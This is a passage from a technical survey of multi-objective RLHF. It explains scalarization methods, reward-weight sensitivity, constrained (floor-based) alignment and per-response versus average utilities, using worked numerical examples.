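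Some recent papers apply the claim to language models. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies it to alignment in general. *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) states that linear reward weighting "provably fails to recover non-convex regions of the Pareto front". *Offline* means the model learns from a fixed set of labelled responses.

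The medium answer is the kind of solution they mean. Among the three answers considered individually, it is Pareto-optimal because neither of the others beats it on both goals. But its combined reward is 0.4 for any weights that sum to 1, and one of the other answers always gets at least 0.5, so a system that must pick a single answer using linear weights will never pick this one. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes this argument about individual responses in a training set, where it is correct because a method that selects training examples by their highest weighted score will never select the medium answer.

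The gap disappears for RLHF policies because they are distributions over answers. Always giving the medium answer has an average reward of 0.4 on each goal and a penalty of 0.11, so its penalised value is 0.290 on each. The policy for equal weights has a penalised value of 0.476 on each. It still gives the medium answer 15.5% of the time, the highest probability under any weights that sum to 1, but only because the reference model gives that answer a third of the time.

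The proposed alternative, *Tchebycheff scalarization*, minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any goal from its ideal value. The smooth version replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which is easier to optimise. Its effect depends on whether it is applied to a policy's average values or to each answer's rewards.

In the vaccine example, ordinary Tchebycheff scalarization selects the same policy as linear weighting when it is applied to the penalised values of the whole policy, with equal weights and the same ideal for both goals. That policy maximises the sum of the two values and splits it evenly, so no other policy can achieve a higher value on its worse goal.

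The worst weighted shortfall gives a different result when it is computed for each answer before averaging. With an ideal reward of 1 for each goal and weights of 1/2, it is 0.5 for the short and long answers and only 0.3 for the medium answer. A policy tilted by these scores gives the medium answer 78.7% of the time. The average reward falls to 0.421 for each goal and the penalised value to 0.378, so the policy for equal linear weights dominates this one on the measures of value used by all three fronts, and has a smaller divergence. A user who will read only one answer may still prefer this policy, but none of the three fronts measures preferences about single answers.

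Zhong and colleagues use both versions. Their theorem covers Tchebycheff scalarization of the policy's values, but their objective for RLHF applies it to the rewards of each response, so the theorem doesn't cover that objective. Bhatnagar and colleagues scalarize the reinforcement-learning problem itself instead of the individual rewards. If the policy can be any distribution and the objectives are average rewards minus a KL penalty, linear weights can also reach the points their approach can reach.

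Tchebycheff scalarization has an advantage on the unanchored front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) finds that linear weights can identify all Pareto-optimal policies when policies may randomise, but rates them as giving less control than the Tchebycheff method. The vaccine example shows this lack of control, because the policy jumps from always short to always long as the brevity weight passes 1/2. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) assumes that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and proves that smooth Tchebycheff scalarization gives a unique Pareto-optimal value vector for each set of preferences. Linear weights also reach the whole front of such a set, so the smooth method's advantage is that it can choose between points on the same face. With linear weights, the KL penalty already makes this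 choice by removing the ties between those points.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained three protein language models on three laboratory datasets, and their method had the highest hypervolume in eight of nine settings. This is evidence that the method works well on those tasks, but not that the competing methods lost because of an inward bend in the front. Their method also standardises the rewards, which could improve results on a convex front too.

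### One set of weights for all prompts

The penalised values are averages over prompts. By the theorem, a policy that is Pareto-optimal for these averages maximises a single weighted sum of them. Each prompt is a separate problem, so the policy must be the tilt with those same weights on every prompt. A system that weighs goals differently on different prompts is therefore Pareto-optimal only if it produces the same policy as some fixed set of weights.

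Suppose two questions are equally common, and both have the short, long and medium answers with the same scores as before. A developer uses weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail for one question, and the reverse for the other. Each policy is Pareto-optimal for its own question. But the penalised value averaged over both questions is 0.399 for each goal, compared with 0.476 when both questions use equal weights.

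The loss arises because the policy trades detail against brevity at different rates on the two questions. At the margin, it gives up four points of detail to gain one of brevity on one question, and four points of brevity to gain one of detail on the other. Moving both slightly towards equal weights therefore gains about four points of each goal for every point of it lost. The average rewards alone don't show this loss, since they are 0.498 with the varying weights and 0.484 with equal ones. But the varying weights have a divergence of 0.99, while the coin toss gets 0.5 on both goals with a divergence of only 0.405.

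Some policy with the same weights on every prompt generally dominates a policy whose weights vary between prompts. Varying the weights does no harm when the different weights produce the same policy on each prompt, for example where the rewards for the two goals differ only by a constant.

This can also happen unintentionally because of how a developer divides up the labeling. Zhong and colleagues consider labelers who weigh the goals differently and each judge a share of the data. If the training objective adds up their rewards in proportion to their shares, the result is the optimal policy for the average weights. They point out that the average weights may not match any labeler's, but the policy is still Pareto-optimal. If instead one labeler judged all the medical questions and another all the legal ones, a flexible model could learn separate weights for each topic, and its policy would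 generally not be Pareto-optimal.

A missing detail may matter more in an answer about drug doses than in one about film plots. The theorem takes the rewards as given, so the rewards should account for this difference by penalising the missing detail more heavily on medical questions. One set of weights can then apply to all prompts. If each prompt has its own KL limit, the weights can vary in size from prompt to prompt, because each limit has its own multiplier, but their ratios stay the same.

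## Choosing the weights: sensitivity, spacing and constraints

Every policy on the penalised front has its own set of weights, but a developer still has to choose which set to use. A weight's effect depends on how the responses to each prompt differ, so the number alone is not much help in choosing. For example, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness doesn't make a model 70% helpful.

### What one more unit of weight does

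For a single prompt, the optimal policy with weights w is π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to w_j is E[r_j]/β, so

∂ log π_w(y) / ∂w_j = (r_j(y) − E[r_j]) / β.

Raising w_j therefore makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average on reward j, and less likely if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by π_w(y) r_i(y) and summing over responses gives the change in the average of reward i:

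∂E[r_i] / ∂w_j = (E[r_i r_j] − E[r_i] E[r_j]) / β = Cov(r_i, r_j) / β.

The covariance is positive if responses that score above average on one reward tend to do so on the other. With many prompts, the effect is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

In the email example with β = 1 and an ethical weight of 2, the model complies 33.0% of the time. The variance of the ethical reward is 0.330 × 0.670 = 0.221, and its covariance with helpfulness is −0.265. Raising the ethical weight by 0.1 should therefore reduce the violation rate by about 0.022 and average helpfulness by about 0.026. The exact solution agrees to three decimal places.

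The covariance of a reward with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so raising a reward's weight while holding the others fixed never lowers its average. It does lower the average of any reward that has negative covariance with it. These effects are symmetric, so raising the weight on ethics changes the average helpfulness reward at the same rate as raising the weight on helpfulness changes the average ethics reward.

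An objective's weight has little effect on prompts where the model's likely responses score about the same on that objective. If the likely responses to 95% of prompts are all harmless, the harmlessness weight mostly affects the other 5%. Increasing the weight also has less effect as the violation rate approaches zero, because the rate has little room left to fall.

Correlations across a whole dataset can be misleading about the effect of changing a weight. Suppose that answers to easy questions are usually short and accurate, while answers to hard questions are usually long and often wrong. Brevity and accuracy are then positively correlated across the dataset. But if the longer of two answers to the same question is usually more accurate, their covariance within each prompt is negative, and a higher weight on brevity makes the model less accurate.

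When the weights must sum to 1, raising one means lowering another, and the average score on the objective whose weight was raised can fall. Suppose every response's score for detail is twice its score for accuracy. Shifting weight from detail to accuracy scales down the combined reward, so the policy moves back towards the reference model and average accuracy drops.

### Interference between objectives

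Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study training runs in which some objectives improve while others get worse. They analyse one update at a time. Each update maximises the average combined score s minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy, where η is the step size. The current policy takes the place of the reference model and 1/η the place of β, so the covariance formula gives the change in objective m:

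change in E[r_m] = η × (average within-prompt covariance of r_m and s) + terms of order η².

They call this the *local covariance law*. If s is a weighted sum of the rewards, the covariance of r_m with s is the same weighted sum of r_m's covariances with each reward, including its own variance. Objective m gets worse when this sum is negative, which happens when r_m's covariances with the other rewards are negative enough to outweigh its variance term.

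The paper's simplest example has two responses, and the one that is worse for objective m has the higher combined score. Each update raises the log-odds of that response by η times the difference in combined score. Suppose a careful answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, a terse one scores 0 and 1, and the weights are 1 on accuracy and 1.5 on brevity. The terse answer then leads by 0.5. If η is 1 and the model starts by giving the terse answer 10% of the time, then after ten updates it gives that answer 94% of the time, and the average accuracy score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.06.

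The KL penalty doesn't stop this drift, because each update measures divergence from the previous policy. Ten updates with η = 1 have the same effect as a single tilt of the starting model with β = 0.1. A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference model would stop the drift at the optimum for the chosen β. The optimiser in this example is maximising the weighted objective as specified, so an unwanted result is a reason to change the weights.

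Lu and Jiang's tests of the law on real models gave mixed results. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on instructions with checkable constraints. The rate of following the constraints rose by 0.19, while helpfulness fell by 0.04. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, but its average covariance was slightly positive, so strictly the law predicted almost no change in helpfulness.

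On mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on almost no prompts. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, so combining the objectives caused most of the loss. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law describing only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a law that holds at every small step should also hold for the sum of the steps. The law also treats prompts as separate problems, but a real network shares its parameters across them.

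They also propose COVER, which raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target, and never lowers it. With the best target, COVER raised final accuracy on the mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.435. The measured covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, eventually to 74% of the total. A preset schedule that steadily raised this weight might have done as well.

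### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced policies

A developer who wants to offer users a range of trade-offs might train five models with brevity weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the vaccine example with β = 0.1, this gives at most three noticeably different models, because the models for 0 and 0.25 are almost the same, and so are those for 0.75 and 1.

The covariance formula explains the clustering. Let the weights be w and 1 − w, and let V be the variance of r₁ − r₂ within a prompt, averaged over prompts. As w rises, the penalised value of the first goal rises at the rate (1 − w)V/β, and that of the second falls at the rate wV/β. The policy therefore moves along the front at the speed

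(V/β) √(w² + (1 − w)²),

which Jiang and colleagues derive for a bandit with a single context. The square root stays between 0.71 and 1, so the variance accounts for most of the differences in speed. At w = 0.5 the model often gives both short and long answers, and V is 0.845. At w = 0.8 it nearly always gives the short one, and V is 0.027. The policy moves about 27 times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.8.

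Their method, SURF, chooses weights that are equally far apart along the front. In the vaccine example, this means bunching them near the middle:

| Weights on brevity | Distances between neighbouring policies |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.03, 0.68, 0.68, 0.03 |
| 0, 0.433, 0.5, 0.567, 1 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 |

When the rewards of all responses are known, one can calculate these weights by adding up the speed from 0 to w and finding where the total reaches each quarter of the front's length. For a language model, nobody knows the speed in advance. SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a model briefly at each one and measures the distances between neighbouring models' values. It uses these distances to estimate how far along the front each weight lies, then picks new weights and continues training the same models. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumptions, the error in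 this estimate shrinks with each round to a floor of order 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between models.

In the experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights. For the same amount of training, the ratio was 2.9 with SURF, but this figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.35 across batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 with even spacing to 0.30 with SURF.

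Evenly spaced policies are useful only if they are on the front. On a treasure-hunting benchmark, averaging the parameters of two trained models gave the most evenly spaced policies of any method, but they were worse than those on the front. Whether the spacing is even also depends on the units of the rewards. If the harmlessness scores have ten times the range of the helpfulness scores, equal distances along the front are mostly equal steps in harmlessness.

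### Setting a floor instead of a weight

People often find it easier to state a requirement, such as "violate in at most 10% of responses", than a weight. The problem is then to maximise E[r₁] − β KL subject to E[r_j] ≥ b_j for each of the other rewards, where b_j is the floor. Give each floor a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0, which charges the policy for falling short and credits it for a surplus:

L(π, λ) = E[r₁ + Σ_j λ_j r_j] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − Σ_j λ_j b_j.

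For fixed multipliers, this is the ordinary RLHF objective with weights (1, λ), minus a constant. Its maximum is β log Z, averaged over prompts, minus that constant:

D(λ) = β E_x log Z_λ(x) − Σ_j λ_j b_j, where Z_λ(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp([r₁ + Σ_j λ_j r_j] / β).

D is the *dual function*, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) writes it in this form. Any policy that meets the floors has L at least as high as its own penalised value, so D(λ) is never below the best value achievable under the floors. The minimum of D equals that best value if some policy exceeds every floor. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this for a single safety limit, using the objective's concavity in the policy.

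The slope of D in λ_j is E[r_j] − b_j, the current policy's surplus over the floor. The second derivatives of D are the covariances divided by β, so D is convex and any local minimum is global. At the minimum, each floor either is met with equality or has a multiplier of zero because the policy would exceed it anyway. The multipliers at the minimum are the weights the developer was looking for.

In the email example with β = 1, a violation rate of at most 0.1 means that the average ethical reward must be at least −0.1. The dual function is then log(0.5e^(2−λ) + 0.3e + 0.2) + 0.1λ:

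| Ethical weight λ | Violation rate | D(λ) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | 1.550 | −0.684 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.616 | −0.230 |
| 3.49 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.540 | 0.076 |

The required weight is about 3.49. The resulting policy complies 10% of the time, redirects 72% and refuses 18%, and its helpfulness minus the KL penalty is 0.470, which equals the minimum of D. The weight is also the rate at which the achievable value rises as the limit is loosened, so allowing one more violation per hundred responses would raise that value by about 0.035.

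If the developer later halves β, the weight that keeps violations at 10% falls to 2.31. The floor stays the same, so it is easier to interpret than the weight.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that with one floor, the search over all policies becomes a search for a single number. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that D is smooth, and strongly convex near its minimum, and bases a two-stage training method on D. Since Z is an average over the reference model's responses, a developer can estimate D by sampling that model before any training. The estimate is poor when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

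Most constrained methods, including Safe RLHF, instead adjust the weight during training, raising it when the policy is below the floor and lowering it otherwise. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the user fixes the weights on the soft objectives, the algorithm finds the multipliers for the hard ones, and both enter the same weighted sum.

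### What an average floor allows

A floor on an average allows violations to be concentrated on a few prompts. This happens at the optimum because a single weight lowers the log-odds of a violation equally on every prompt, so the prompts that started worst remain worst. Suppose the helpful model's violation rate is 1% on nine prompts in ten and 99.9% on the tenth. With β = 1, a weight of 2.26 lowers the average rate to 10%. The rate falls to 0.1% on the easy prompts but only to 99% on the hard ones.

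Graded harm scores also let very safe answers offset unsafe ones, a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". Many systems score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below, and require the average score to be no higher than zero. If unsafe answers score 2 and safe ones −3, a model can meet the limit while giving unsafe answers 60% of the time. One set of the paper's experiments started from a model that met its average limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. The paper's method prevents this offsetting.

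A separate limit for each prompt would prevent the pile-up. In the example with easy and hard prompts, limiting violations to 10% on every prompt requires a weight of 9.1 on the hard prompts and zero on the easy ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) considers tuning a multiplier for each prompt too tedious, and enforces its own limit only on average. It also rejects a limit on every response, arguing that optimising for the worst possible response is brittle.

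Training may also fail to meet the floor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that meets the limit with a chosen probability.

### Floors from preference data alone

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO; Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoids the arbitrary zero of Bradley-Terry scores by setting floors on win rates. It defines a policy's value on each goal as the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that generated the data. A floor of 0.5 on harmlessness then requires people to judge the model at least as harmless as the answers in the dataset. The algorithm maximises the win rate on a primary goal, minus a KL penalty of strength τ, subject to floors on the other goals.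 The solution is again an exponential tilt, with win rates in place of rewards.

However, their formula finds the multipliers without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, and they rescale the ratios π/π_ref only afterwards. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the reference model gives two responses equally often. One wins 90% of the time on the primary goal and 20% on the secondary goal, and the other wins 30% and 80%. With a floor of 0.5 on the secondary goal, the correct multiplier is 1, which leaves the two responses equally likely. In the unnormalised problem, the ratios at a multiplier of zero are about 2,981 and 7.4, so the weighted secondary win rate is about 301. This is above the floor, so the multiplier stays at zero. After rescaling, the policy gives the first response 99.8% of the time, and its secondary win rate is 0.20, below the floor.

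Agnihotri and colleagues account for errors in the data. The primary goal only requires ranking responses correctly, but a floor depends on the value of the estimated win rate. MOPO therefore applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate, the lowest win rate that could result from reweighting the data within a limited KL divergence.

In practice, nobody knows good values for the floors in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each floor to a fixed fraction of what a recent policy achieved, and replaces the reference model with a recent policy at the same time. If the fraction were 0.9 and the policy fell to its floor every time, the win rate could drop to 35% of its original value after ten resets. The moving floors may help find good trade-offs, but they do not guarantee any level that the developer chose at the start.

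### The cost of fixing the weights in advance

However a developer chooses the weights, some users will want different ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* compares a model trained for one set of weights with an ideal system. The ideal system first learns the user's weights, then picks the best response the reference model could give. If the best response under the user's weights differs from the best under the training weights, the trained model does worse than the ideal system when β is small enough.

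Even with the right weights, a trained model would fall short of the ideal system, which has no KL penalty and always finds the best response. In the vaccine example with β = 0.1, suppose the developer trains with a weight of 0.8 on brevity and a user wants 0.2. Under the user's weights, the model's answers score 0.205 on average, compared with 0.8 for the long answer. A model trained with the user's weights would average 0.791, so the wrong weights account for nearly all of the loss. Even the untrained reference model would serve this user better, with an average of 0.467.

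In penalised value, and for any β, training with weights w for a user with weights w′ costs

β KL(π_w ‖ π_w′) ≈ (variance of the difference between the two combined rewards) / (2β),

where the approximation holds for small differences in weights. In the vaccine example, training for 0.5 when the user wants 0.55 costs only 0.010, while training for 0.8 when the user wants 0.2 costs 0.586. With β = 1, the larger mismatch costs 0.122.

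The paper therefore recommends a stronger penalty when the developer is unsure of the users' weights and cannot choose among responses afterwards. If the weights are stable and the system can draw only a few responses per prompt, it favours training the model with those weights, since the best response may not be among those few.

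## Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

Weights and floors both describe what a developer wants from a model's average rewards. But someone who asks how vaccines work reads one answer, and may want it to be both fairly short and fairly detailed. A model that alternates between very short answers and very long ones can have good averages even though every answer would disappoint this reader.

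### One answer or the average of many

A *utility function* u turns a vector of rewards into one number. One can apply u to each response's rewards and then average, E[u(r)], or average the rewards first and then apply u, u(E[r]). In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the first is called *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) and the second *scalarised expected returns* (SER). They are equal if u is a weighted sum. Otherwise they can rank policies differently, as *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) illustrates with a choice between lotteries.

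In the vaccine example, the short, long and medium answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for brevity and detail, with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1. Let u be the smaller of the two rewards. The table compares the policy for equal linear weights with the policy that is optimal when u scores each response:

| | Equal linear weights | Smaller reward of each response |
|---|---|---|
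| Probability of the medium answer | 0.155 | 0.965 |
| Average rewards | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.404, 0.404 |
| Smaller of the two averages | 0.484 | 0.404 |
| Average of the smaller reward | 0.062 | 0.386 |
| Divergence from the reference model | 0.081 | 0.921 |

Whether the utility should apply to average outcomes or to each episode depends on who bears the outcomes. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so averages are enough. If the employer fines every late arrival, the utility should apply to each journey. Roijers and colleagues, in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recommend the per-episode form when each episode serves a different user, as when each patient is treated once. Most of a chatbot's answers also go to different people,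 and a good answer to one person doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

### A utility for each response is just another reward

In an MDP, when utility is a non-linear function of the episode's total rewards, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected as well as on the current state. For example, a robot maximizing the smaller of two totals should pursue whichever total is behind. The ordinary Bellman equation leaves out past rewards, so it no longer holds.

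In the bandit there is only one reward vector per response. Any function of that vector is itself a reward, and the exact solution applies unchanged:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(u(r(x, y)) / β) / Z(x).

For the vaccine question, the smaller reward is 0 for the short and long answers and 0.4 for the medium one. Tilting multiplies the medium answer's probability by e⁴, or 54.6, and leaves the other two unchanged, so after normalization the medium answer's probability is 54.6/56.6, or about 96.5%. The formula also holds at the level of single tokens, because the whole reward arrives at the end of the response.

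Xiong and Singh (2025) point out in *Projection Optimization* that, without linear weights, one can no longer obtain the optimum by multiplying together powers of the models trained on one reward each. The zero point of each reward also matters. Adding 0.4 to every brevity score changes neither a Bradley-Terry model's predictions nor the optimum for linear weights. But it raises the long answer's smaller reward from 0 to 0.4, equal to the medium answer's, and the policy then gives each of them 49.5% of the time. A developer who takes the smaller of two learned scores therefore relies on a comparison between scales that the preference data does not supply.

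OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a non-linear utility for each response, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). One model scores the response's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A severe violation gets zero reward however helpful it is. Constructive alternatives and well-explained refusals count as helpful, so a safe redirection can still earn a high reward.

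The product does not put safety strictly first, because a safe but useless answer also gets zero. In the email example, suppose the (helpfulness, safety) scores are (1, 0) for complying, (0.5, 1) for redirecting and (0, 1) for a bare refusal. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy redirects 98.5% of the time, complies 1.1% and refuses 0.4%. Complying is 2.5 times as likely as refusing, the same ratio as in the reference model.

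The rewards can also come from different people judging the same response. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, rank candidate responses by −(1/b) log E[exp(−bR)], where R is a rater's score and b sets how strongly the ranking avoids risk. Suppose half the raters give one response 1 and the other half give it 0.2, while everyone gives another response 0.55. The first has the higher mean, 0.6, but with b = 5 the formula gives it 0.335 and the second 0.55, so the method picks the second. Without several ratings per response, the method estimates disagreement from a reward model's scores. Zou and colleagues do not claim that their guarantee for human ratings covers this estimate.

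### A utility for averages depends on the whole policy

When u applies to averages, a response has no fixed utility. If a model already gives mostly short answers, another short answer does not raise the smaller average, but a long one does. No reward for single responses can represent this preference unless it depends on the rest of the policy.

Linear weights can nevertheless produce the optimal policy. Let J_i be the average of reward i minus the KL penalty. If u never falls when some J_i rises, at least one of its optimal policies lies on the penalised front, and every policy there is the exponential tilt for some weights. The difficulty is that the right weights depend on the solution. Where u is smooth, they are proportional to its slopes at the optimum. Xiong and Singh use the weighted *p-norm*,

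u(J) = (Σ_i α_i J_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1,

where the α_i are importance weights that sum to 1. The corresponding linear weights are proportional to α_i J_i^(p−1). With p = 0.5, equal α and an optimum at (0.64, 0.16), the second goal gets twice the weight of the first because it is doing worse. At p = 1 the p-norm is an ordinary weighted sum, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest J_i.

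That last case includes *worst-group* objectives, which treat each user group's reward as a separate goal and maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. Suppose 80% of users want brevity and 20% want detail. Weighting the rewards by group size gives the first group an average reward of 0.987 and the second 0.010. The worst-group optimum gives both groups 0.484.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, show how to find the weights for this case. The smallest J_i equals the smallest weighted average of the J_i over all weights that sum to 1, so the problem is a game in which the policy maximises and an opponent picks the weights. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the order of the moves doesn't matter. If the opponent moves first, the policy's best reply is the exponential tilt, and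 what remains is to minimise

β E_x log Z_w(x)

over the weights, which is again a convex problem. If the reference model gave the short answer 60% of the time and the others 20% each, equal weights would produce averages of 0.72 for brevity and 0.26 for detail. The minimum is at weights of 0.445 and 0.555, which bring both averages to 0.49.

In the original vaccine example, maximising the smaller of the two average rewards leads to equal weights on the rewards. The resulting policy therefore rarely gives the answer that it would give nearly every time if it were trained to maximise the average of the smaller reward.

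Son and colleagues' decoder solves the game again for each block of text, using sampled continuations, and then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value. If each block is a whole answer and the candidates include the short and long ones, the decoder never picks the medium one. The same is true of any system that chooses a single answer by linear weights. The balance holds for the random policy in the calculation, but a user receives only one answer.

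### Projection Optimization

Xiong and Singh's method handles other p-norms by solving a series of problems with linear weights. Their paper first presents the p-norm as a reward for a single response, but the algorithm and its theorems apply it to the penalised averages. The user chooses a level c, and the *target set* W contains every vector of non-negative values whose p-norm is at least c. With p ≤ 1 this set is convex. The algorithm then works as follows:

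1. Find the best policy for the current linear weights.
2. Calculate its penalised values and average them with those of all earlier policies.
3. Find the point of W closest to this running average. The direction from the average to that point, rescaled to sum to 1, gives the next weights.
4. After T rounds, return a policy that picks one of the T policies at random for each response.

Take the vaccine example with the smallest value as the utility and c at its best achievable level, 0.476. Starting with all the weight on brevity shows how the method corrects itself:

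| Round | Weights | Values of this round's policy | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.890, −0.107 | 0.890, −0.107 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −0.107, 0.890 | 0.392, 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.476, 0.476 | 0.420, 0.420 |

The weights then stay equal, and after ten rounds the running average is 0.459 for each goal. The returned mixture does better, with 0.461 for each goal after only two rounds, because mixing policies lowers their KL penalty.

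For a fixed set of comparisons, Xiong and Singh prove that, with high probability, the mixture's distance from W exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most the sum of two errors. One shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons per goal, provided the data covers the relevant responses. The other is of order B√(m/T) for m goals, T rounds and rewards between 0 and B. The theorem assumes that each reward is linear in known features and that every linear problem is solved exactly. In the version that collects data during learning, the bound also contains a polynomial in exp(1/β), and exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

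A small distance from W is also not quite the same as a high utility. If c is too low, many policies reach W and the algorithm does not favour the best of them. If c is too high, the algorithm minimises a geometric distance, which need not maximise the p-norm. For the smallest value, Xiong and Singh show that an error of e in c reduces utility by at most (√m + 1)e, or about 2.4e with two goals.

The method comes from David Blackwell's theory of approachability, which studies when a player can steer average payoffs into a target set. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the classical result needs exact best responses, which neural policies trained with approximate values do not provide.

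Xiong and Singh also depart from their theorem in their experiments. They mix models trained on one reward each, run seven rounds, and average the weights instead of the policies. With p = 0.5 and equal importance for harmlessness and helpfulness, the distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for fixed linear weights and 1.314 for a model trained on the p-norm of each response's rewards. The last comparison is uneven because that model optimised a utility for single responses, while the test measured averages. For harmlessness and humour, fixed weights did about as well (0.723) as the new method (0.720). Compared with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier worst-group method, the new method had a higher score on the goal with the lower average reward for one pair of goals (0.034 against −0.135) and a lower one for the other pair (1.097 against 1.146).

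### Why average reward against average violation hides the difference

Average helpfulness and average harm don't show whether the helpful answers are also the harmful ones. Suppose one model gives a helpful but harmful answer half the time and a useless but harmless one otherwise, while another gives a helpful, harmless answer half the time and a useless, harmful one otherwise. Both are helpful in 50% of answers and harmful in 50%, so a plot of the two averages puts them at the same point. If helpfulness counts only in harmless answers, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests by averaging helpfulness only over the responses graded safe.

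Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, demonstrate a similar effect in Craftax, a survival game. In one of their tasks, killing a harmless creature is an easy way to get food and counts as a violation. They trained some agents with fixed linear weights, some with a penalty that adapts to keep average violations under a limit, and some with a utility for each episode. Under that utility, game score counts almost in full while the episode stays within a budget of violations and almost not at all once it exceeds the budget. Here are three agents with similar scores, judged against a budget of one violation per episode:

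| Training | Average score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes over budget | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

On a plot of average score against average violations, all the methods lie along one curve. Singh and colleagues explain that both averages are linear in the share of time an agent spends on each action in each state, so linear weights already reach the edge of what is achievable, and no agent trained on another utility can lie beyond it. To rule out the possibility that the per-episode agent's results came only from seeing more information, they gave a linear agent the same running totals of score and violations. Its results stayed close to those of the other linear agents.

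The fixed-weight agent broke the rule nearly twice as often overall, which accounts for some of its bad episodes. The adaptive penalty is the fairer comparison, and the gap with it is small. That gap was much larger in a task that limits how much wood the agent may harvest. In the worst tenth of episodes there, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations and the adaptive penalty averaged 3.73, though one training run in that task collapsed. Singh and colleagues used three runs per setting and a single game. Their per-episode agent killed a creature in about half its episodes, because its budget allowed one.

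### Putting ethics strictly first

*SPA* (2025) poses a lexicographic problem like Neufeld's, in which harmlessness comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. It says that optimising harmlessness fully before turning to helpfulness is infeasible, and approximates the order by training on suitably selected preference pairs.

Helpfulness has no effect under a lexicographic rule if both averages include the KL penalty. Only one policy maximises the ethical reward minus the penalty, so there are no ties for helpfulness to break. In the email example with β = 1 and an ethical reward of −1 or 0, that policy still complies 27% of the time. The rule makes sense only if it first maximises the average ethical reward without the penalty, then breaks ties by helpfulness minus the penalty. The optimal policy is then the helpful model with compliance removed.

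A weighted sum can rank single responses in the right order. Let δ be the smallest gap between two different ethical scores, and Δ₁ the range of the helpfulness scores. If w_e exceeds Δ₁/δ, every more ethical response has a higher combined reward than every less ethical one. (If ethical scores vary continuously, δ can be as small as one likes and no finite weight is enough.) But the policy samples from all the responses instead of taking the top one. For a response y′ that is less ethical than y,

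π*(y′)/π*(y) ≤ [π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)] exp(−(w_e δ − Δ₁)/β).

In the email example, δ is 1 and Δ₁ is 2, so any weight above 2 ranks compliance last. At a weight of 2.5, the model still complies 23% of the time. Increasing the weight can bring the policy arbitrarily close to the strict rule, but no finite weight makes it match the rule exactly.

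## Multi-objective direct preference optimization and what its proof guarantees

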